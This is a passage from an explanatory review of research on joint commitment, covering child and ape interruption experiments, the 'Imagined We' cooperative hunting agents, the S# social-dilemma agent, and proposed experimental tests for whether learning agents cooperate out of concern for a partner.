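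Three chimpanzees are too few to represent a species, and the researchers may have missed subtle signals because they could not reliably record where the animals looked. But the same three chimpanzees did know how to ask people for help, since in other studies they had handed people containers that they couldn't open themselves.

### A partner or a tool?

Warneken and colleagues concluded that the children had formed a joint goal with the adult and were trying to restore it. But the children may simply have needed him, since a child cannot get the toy out of the elevator alone. Pointing at the cylinder may then be like pressing the button of a machine that has stopped working. Warneken and colleagues call this the "social tool" interpretation and accept that they cannot fully rule it out.

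They give three replies to the objection that the child may be using the adult as a tool. The first is that even a child who does this has understood that the task has two roles, which is true but does not tell us about motive. The second is that the chimpanzees, which do use people as tools in other situations, never tried to re-engage their partner. This suggests that the species differ, but the difference could lie in communication or in understanding the task. The third and best reply is that 30 of the 32 children put a toy back into the apparatus at least once after getting it out, so they wanted more than the toy. However, a child who enjoys the game still needs someone to play it with, and so may still be using the adult as a tool.

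A better test is to vary the commitment. In 2009, Gräfenhain, Behne and colleagues interrupted games between an adult and two- and three-year-olds, only some of which the child and adult had committed to play together. *Potential evidence of reengagement attempts following interruptions of a triadic social game* (Heesen, Bangerter and colleagues, 2025) reports that children tried to re-engage the adult more often when there was a commitment, and that three-year-olds showed this difference more than two-year-olds. This is good evidence that commitment matters to three-year-olds, but weaker support for the original interpretation, because the children in the 2006 experiment were 18 and 24 months old and may have been too young to make the distinction.

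*Three-year-olds' understanding of the consequences of joint commitments* (Gräfenhain, Carpenter and Tomasello, 2013) examined what children do for a partner who needs help. Each child either agreed to assemble a puzzle with a puppet or worked on a separate puzzle beside it. Children with a joint commitment were more likely to wait for the puppet, help it and take over its role when necessary. But a child who shares a puzzle also needs the puppet's part done, so helping may again have served the child's own goal.

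### Apes that try to bring a partner back

Heesen and colleagues suspected that the chimpanzees in the 2006 experiment had been too young. They used a garden hose to play tug-of-war with 5 adult chimpanzees, 13 adult bonobos and 5 infant bonobos. Adult apes are much stronger than people, so the adults had to pull gently to keep the game going. After a few pulls, the human player dropped the hose and stood still, either facing the ape or with their back turned.

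More than 60 per cent of the adult apes signalled to the human during their first interruption. Adults also often used behaviours from the game, such as handing back the hose. The infant bonobos rarely signalled, and none did so in its first interruption. When infants did signal, they mostly touched the person and rarely did anything related to the game.

The infants were two and a half to four and a half years old, close in age to the chimpanzees that Warneken and colleagues tested, so age could explain much of the earlier result. However, the infants' and adults' sessions differed in more than age. The infants usually played inside the cage with the women who had raised them, while the adults played through the mesh, often with people they hardly knew. There were also no infant chimpanzees. The adults' signals show that re-engagement is not unique to humans, but an ape can't play tug-of-war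 alone, so the social tool interpretation applies to these signals as well.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Bonobos engage in joint commitment*, Heesen, Bangerter and colleagues (2020) tried to separate commitment to a partner from a wish to finish an activity. They interrupted bonobos that were grooming each other, and others that were grooming themselves or playing alone. A keeper either called one animal over for food or rattled a door as if feeding were about to begin. When the keeper called one animal, grooming partners resumed 80 per cent of the time and solitary animals 50 per cent. When the keeper rattled the door, the rates were 83 and 66 per cent.

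A simple wish to resume, without any commitment to the partner, could explain most of these gaps, because either of two grooming partners can restart the activity. If each independently had a 50 per cent chance of doing so, and the other never refused, the pair would resume 75 per cent of the time. With a 66 per cent chance each, they would resume 88 per cent of the time. The observed rates of 80 and 83 per cent are close to these figures.

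In the same experiment, the bonobo that had been grooming was also more likely to restart the session than the one being groomed. If bonobos resumed only for the pleasure of being groomed, the recipient should have restarted it more often. The groomer may still have expected something in return later.

### Holding to one goal

Researchers have also built joint commitment into artificial agents. Tang and colleagues designed a computer game in which three hunters chase one, two or four prey. The prey are faster than the hunters, so the team does best by chasing one at a time. All three hunters receive a reward of 1 whenever any of them touches a prey. They cannot talk, and if each picked a target at random, all three would choose the same one 1/4 of the time with two prey and 1/16 of the time with four.

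The researchers compared human teams with two kinds of artificial team. Reward Sharing hunters learned by multi-agent reinforcement learning to maximise the shared reward. Imagined We hunters treat the team as if a single mind, "We", controlled all three bodies, and each tries to work out which prey "We" is after:

1. The hunter keeps a probability for each prey being the team's target and samples one prey from these probabilities.
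2. It plans how the whole team should chase that prey, and carries out its own part of the plan.
3. It watches what all three hunters actually do and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule.

Suppose there are two prey, A and B, and hunters move towards the team's target 80 per cent of the time. Two hunters move towards A and one towards B. These moves have a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 if the target is A, and 0.032 if it is B. If the hunters started with even odds, each now gives A a probability of 80 per cent, including the one that was chasing B. The chance that all three next choose the same prey rises from 25 per cent to 52 per cent, and further moves usually bring them closer to agreement.

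Reward Sharing hunters did well with one prey, but their teamwork broke down as the number of prey increased. A later version of the study, *Joint commitment in human cooperative hunting through an “Imagined We”* (2025), found that people and Imagined We hunters consistently performed well, regardless of the number or speed of the prey, by committing to a single one. In an example trial from its dataset with four prey, the hunters caught one prey 15 times and never caught the other three. In a demonstration on the paper's project page, three Reward Sharing hunters each chased a different prey and caught nothing.

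Imagined We hunters could also replace people in a human team without lowering its performance, whereas each additional Reward Sharing hunter made the team worse. In another demonstration, a Reward Sharing hunter kept chasing its own prey while two people chased a different one together. Eventually one person gave up on the joint chase, and all three ended up chasing different prey.

The 2025 paper concludes that people cooperate through joint commitment and not merely because they share rewards. The human results fit this, but the comparison between the models is less conclusive than it seems. Like the Reward Sharing hunters, Tang and colleagues' Imagined We hunters plan their movements with a policy learned by multi-agent reinforcement learning. They differ mainly in assuming the team has a single target and inferring what it is. The result therefore shows that one type of shared-reward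 training did not produce this ability, but another network or training method might.

The experiment also tests whether hunters can stick to a goal, not whether they can recover from a defection. Minglu Zhao (2023) points out in *Imagined We* that agents with a shared reward have no incentive to stop cooperating. A hunter that chases the wrong prey loses as much as its partners do, so it has made a mistake rather than defected. Imagined We hunters have no way to call back a partner that has left, and would probably keep trying to infer a common target from its movements.

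### An agent that makes proposals and threats

*Cooperating with Machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2017) introduced S# (pronounced "S sharp"), which may be the closest that a learning agent designed for social dilemmas comes to re-engaging a partner. S# computes a set of strategies, called experts, from the rules of the game. It regularly chooses among the experts that could earn at least as much as it currently expects to be able to earn, preferring those that fit any plan its partner has proposed. It follows the chosen expert for several rounds and then adjusts its expectations to the rewards it received.

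S# can also send messages from a list of 19, including proposals, praise and threats. In the main study, 66 people played three repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma, either with each other or with S#. Allowing messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, whether people played with each other or with S#. S# used more threats and insults than people did, and less praise.

After a partner defects, S# can threaten it or propose a better arrangement without giving up any reward. S# can also forgive, because a new proposal from the partner can lead it to choose a cooperative expert again. But designers wrote the messages and the rules for sending them, so S# did not learn to re-engage partners by trial and error, and its threats are no better evidence of its motives than amTFT's countdown is.

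Crandall and colleagues' measures also concern how cooperation starts and lasts. They counted the rounds a pair needed to reach two consecutive rounds of mutual cooperation, and the share of pairs that never deviated afterwards. S# rarely deviated. People deviated more often, which almost always left them worse off. Neither measure shows how many pairs returned to cooperation after a deviation, or whether a message brought them back.

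Many of the people also broke promises they had made in their messages. *Words are not Wind* (2023) models a prisoner's dilemma in which players make joint commitments in public and their reputations depend on whether they keep them. Players can cooperate without an institution to enforce the commitments, and observers don't have to agree on which actions are good, because the presence of a commitment gives them a common basis for judging. A public commitment also marks when the joint activity began, so an experimenter can tell that a partner who stops has broken off and did not just happen to be cooperating for a while.

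Among agents that learn entirely from rewards, clear cases of re-engagement are hard to find. Opponent-shaping agents and the frozen agent that induces an ordinary learner to cooperate both influence a partner's future behaviour through rewards and penalties over many games. When a particular partner stops cooperating, they do not respond with an action meant to bring it back. The GPT-4o agents that explained their fishing norm to a greedy newcomer did something like this, but they already knew from human text how people talk to someone who takes too much, and the newcomer had never been part of their arrangement.

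### What an environment has to offer

Many common test environments, including the donation game and Cleanup, make re-engagement impossible or hard to recognise. An environment suited to the question needs at least four features:

- The agent can observe that its partner has stopped.
- It has an action directed at the partner that differs from doing its own share of the work, such as sending a signal or handing over a tool.
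- The partner can notice this action and respond to it.
- The agent has something else worth doing, so that trying to bring the partner back has a cost.

A grid version of the tube task could meet all four conditions. Two agents would pull on opposite handles to release food worth 1 to each per step, and either could leave to pick berries worth 0.2. An agent could also carry a handle to its partner. An experimenter would stop one agent and record whether the other waited, left for the berries, or brought its partner the handle.

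Whether a reinforcement learner tries to re-engage its partner would depend heavily on how the partner behaved during training. In the experiment by Warneken and colleagues, the adult resumed after 15 seconds whatever the child did, so the child's signals had no effect. An agent trained with such a partner would learn to wait or pick berries. The children must have learned elsewhere that people usually respond when someone points or calls.

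Now suppose that an agent can bring its partner back in two steps by carrying the handle over, instead of waiting 15 steps for it to return. Over those 15 steps, picking berries earns 15 × 0.2 = 3, while fetching the partner earns nothing for two steps and then 1 per step, for a total of 13. The agent should therefore learn to re-engage its partner even if its training reward is only its own food. It would look a lot like the children, but its behaviour would also be consistent with treating its partner as a tool.

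### Does persistence reveal a motive?

Warneken and colleagues argue that if the children had been interested only in the toys, they should at least have begun by trying to get them alone. A more general version of this argument can be applied to any agent:

1. An agent that cooperates only as a means to its own reward will stop when its partner stops, because cooperating no longer benefits it.
2. This agent kept cooperating, or tried to bring its partner back.
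3. It therefore has a motive to cooperate that goes beyond its own reward.

The argument is valid, but its first premise is false in many repeated games. Take the donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and a 0.9 probability of another round after each one. If the partner has defected and would otherwise keep defecting, cooperating once more lowers the agent's payoff by 1. If this restores mutual cooperation, the agent gains 2 a round for an expected nine further rounds, or 18 in total. A selfish agent should therefore try again if it thinks the chance of success is above one in 18. If the probability of another round is 0.99, that threshold falls to one in 198.

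The premise is even less plausible when a task needs two participants. The agent cannot get the reward alone, so the more it values the reward, the more reason it has to fetch its partner. The children had already done the task with the adult before the first interruption, and some may have realised by then that trying alone was pointless.

An agent may also persist because it hasn't detected a change. If a frozen policy cannot see its partner, or if training never rewarded it for responding to its partner's actions, it will do the same thing whether the partner is working, idle or gone. The agents that specialised in cleaning may be an example. They kept cleaning when their group changed radically, possibly because doing so had worked in training.

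Cooperation is also weak evidence of motive when it requires little sacrifice. In the simple learning model used earlier, an agent facing a constant defector becomes less forgiving at a rate proportional to the reward it gives up by cooperating. If it gives up 0.01 instead of 1, this change happens a hundred times more slowly, and the agent may still be cooperating when the experiment ends. Sometimes an agent gets back at least as much reward as it gives up, as in the Trading Game, where tolerating theft kept a third agent out of the way.

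An agent's refusal to keep cooperating also doesn't prove that it never cared about its partner, though people sometimes draw that conclusion. An agent whose reward penalises unequal outcomes will cooperate with a cooperator, even when it could gain by exploiting that partner, and still refuse to work for a defector. On Gilbert's account, a committed partner is entitled to demand that the other continue, and it can make that demand by refusing to work until the other does.

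### Removing the other explanations

Persistence would be better evidence of a motive if an experimenter had removed the other reasons for it. A trained agent can be said to have a motive, in a fairly modest sense, if it acts to benefit its partner or to keep the joint activity going even when doing so cannot increase its own payoff. Three changes to the experiment would help test for such a motive.

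In the last round of a donation game, cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by c and cannot bring anything back. If an agent knows the game is ending and still gives to a partner that defected in the previous round, it isn't doing so for later reward. Some language models play differently when they know when the game will end, so the last round is a practical control for them. For an agent trained from scratch, a countdown in its observations would signal the end.

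The experimenter can remove the agent's own stake by giving it its full reward early, so that only the partner still needs the joint activity. Tang and colleagues report that three-year-olds who received their share of a reward early kept working until their partner had received a share too. Chimpanzees in a similar situation stopped helping once they had their own reward. Zhao adds that the children helped more often than when someone merely asked for help outside a joint activity. The children's behavior is better evidence of commitment than the interruption experiments, because they no longer needed their partner to get anything for themselves. They may still have wanted approval, or simply to finish the task.

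An experimenter can make the partner stop cooperating but show the agent observations in which the partner still cooperates. A generous tit-for-tat player with q = 2/3 would then cooperate in every round, compared with two-thirds of rounds when it sees the partner defect. If an agent behaves the same in both cases, it is not responding to the partner's defection, so its continued cooperation cannot be an attempt to bring the partner back.

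A further change is needed to tell a habit from concern for the partner, since an agent with either would keep giving in the last round and after receiving its own full reward. The experimenter can make the gifts worthless to the partner while their cost to the agent stays the same. If each change is visible to the agent, the simplest explanations lead to different predictions about an agent that has kept giving to a defector:

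| Why the agent keeps giving | Known last round | Agent has nothing to gain from its partner | Gifts no longer benefit the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| It expects the partner to give in return | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Habit | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| It acts to benefit its partner | Continues | Continues | Stops |

These tests are easy to get wrong with a frozen policy, which no longer learns from rewards. If an experimenter changes the payoffs but not what the agent observes, the agent will behave as before. A selfish agent that never met a final round in training, or never had its own share guaranteed, could then keep giving and appear to pass. The agent therefore has to observe the countdown, its own stake and its partner's stake, and all three have to vary during training.

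To check whether the tests work, the experimenter could train two reference groups under the same varied conditions, one only on its own payoffs and the other on a reward that includes its partner's. In the last round, the selfish group should stop giving, while the other should continue if the partner's payoff has enough weight. If both groups behave the same way, the test cannot be used to infer a third agent's motives. The re-engagement test needs the same check. In the tube task, selfish agents should fetch a partner while there is food to gain and stop once their own share is guaranteed. If they do not, the fact that another agent kept carrying the handle over is not evidence about its motives.
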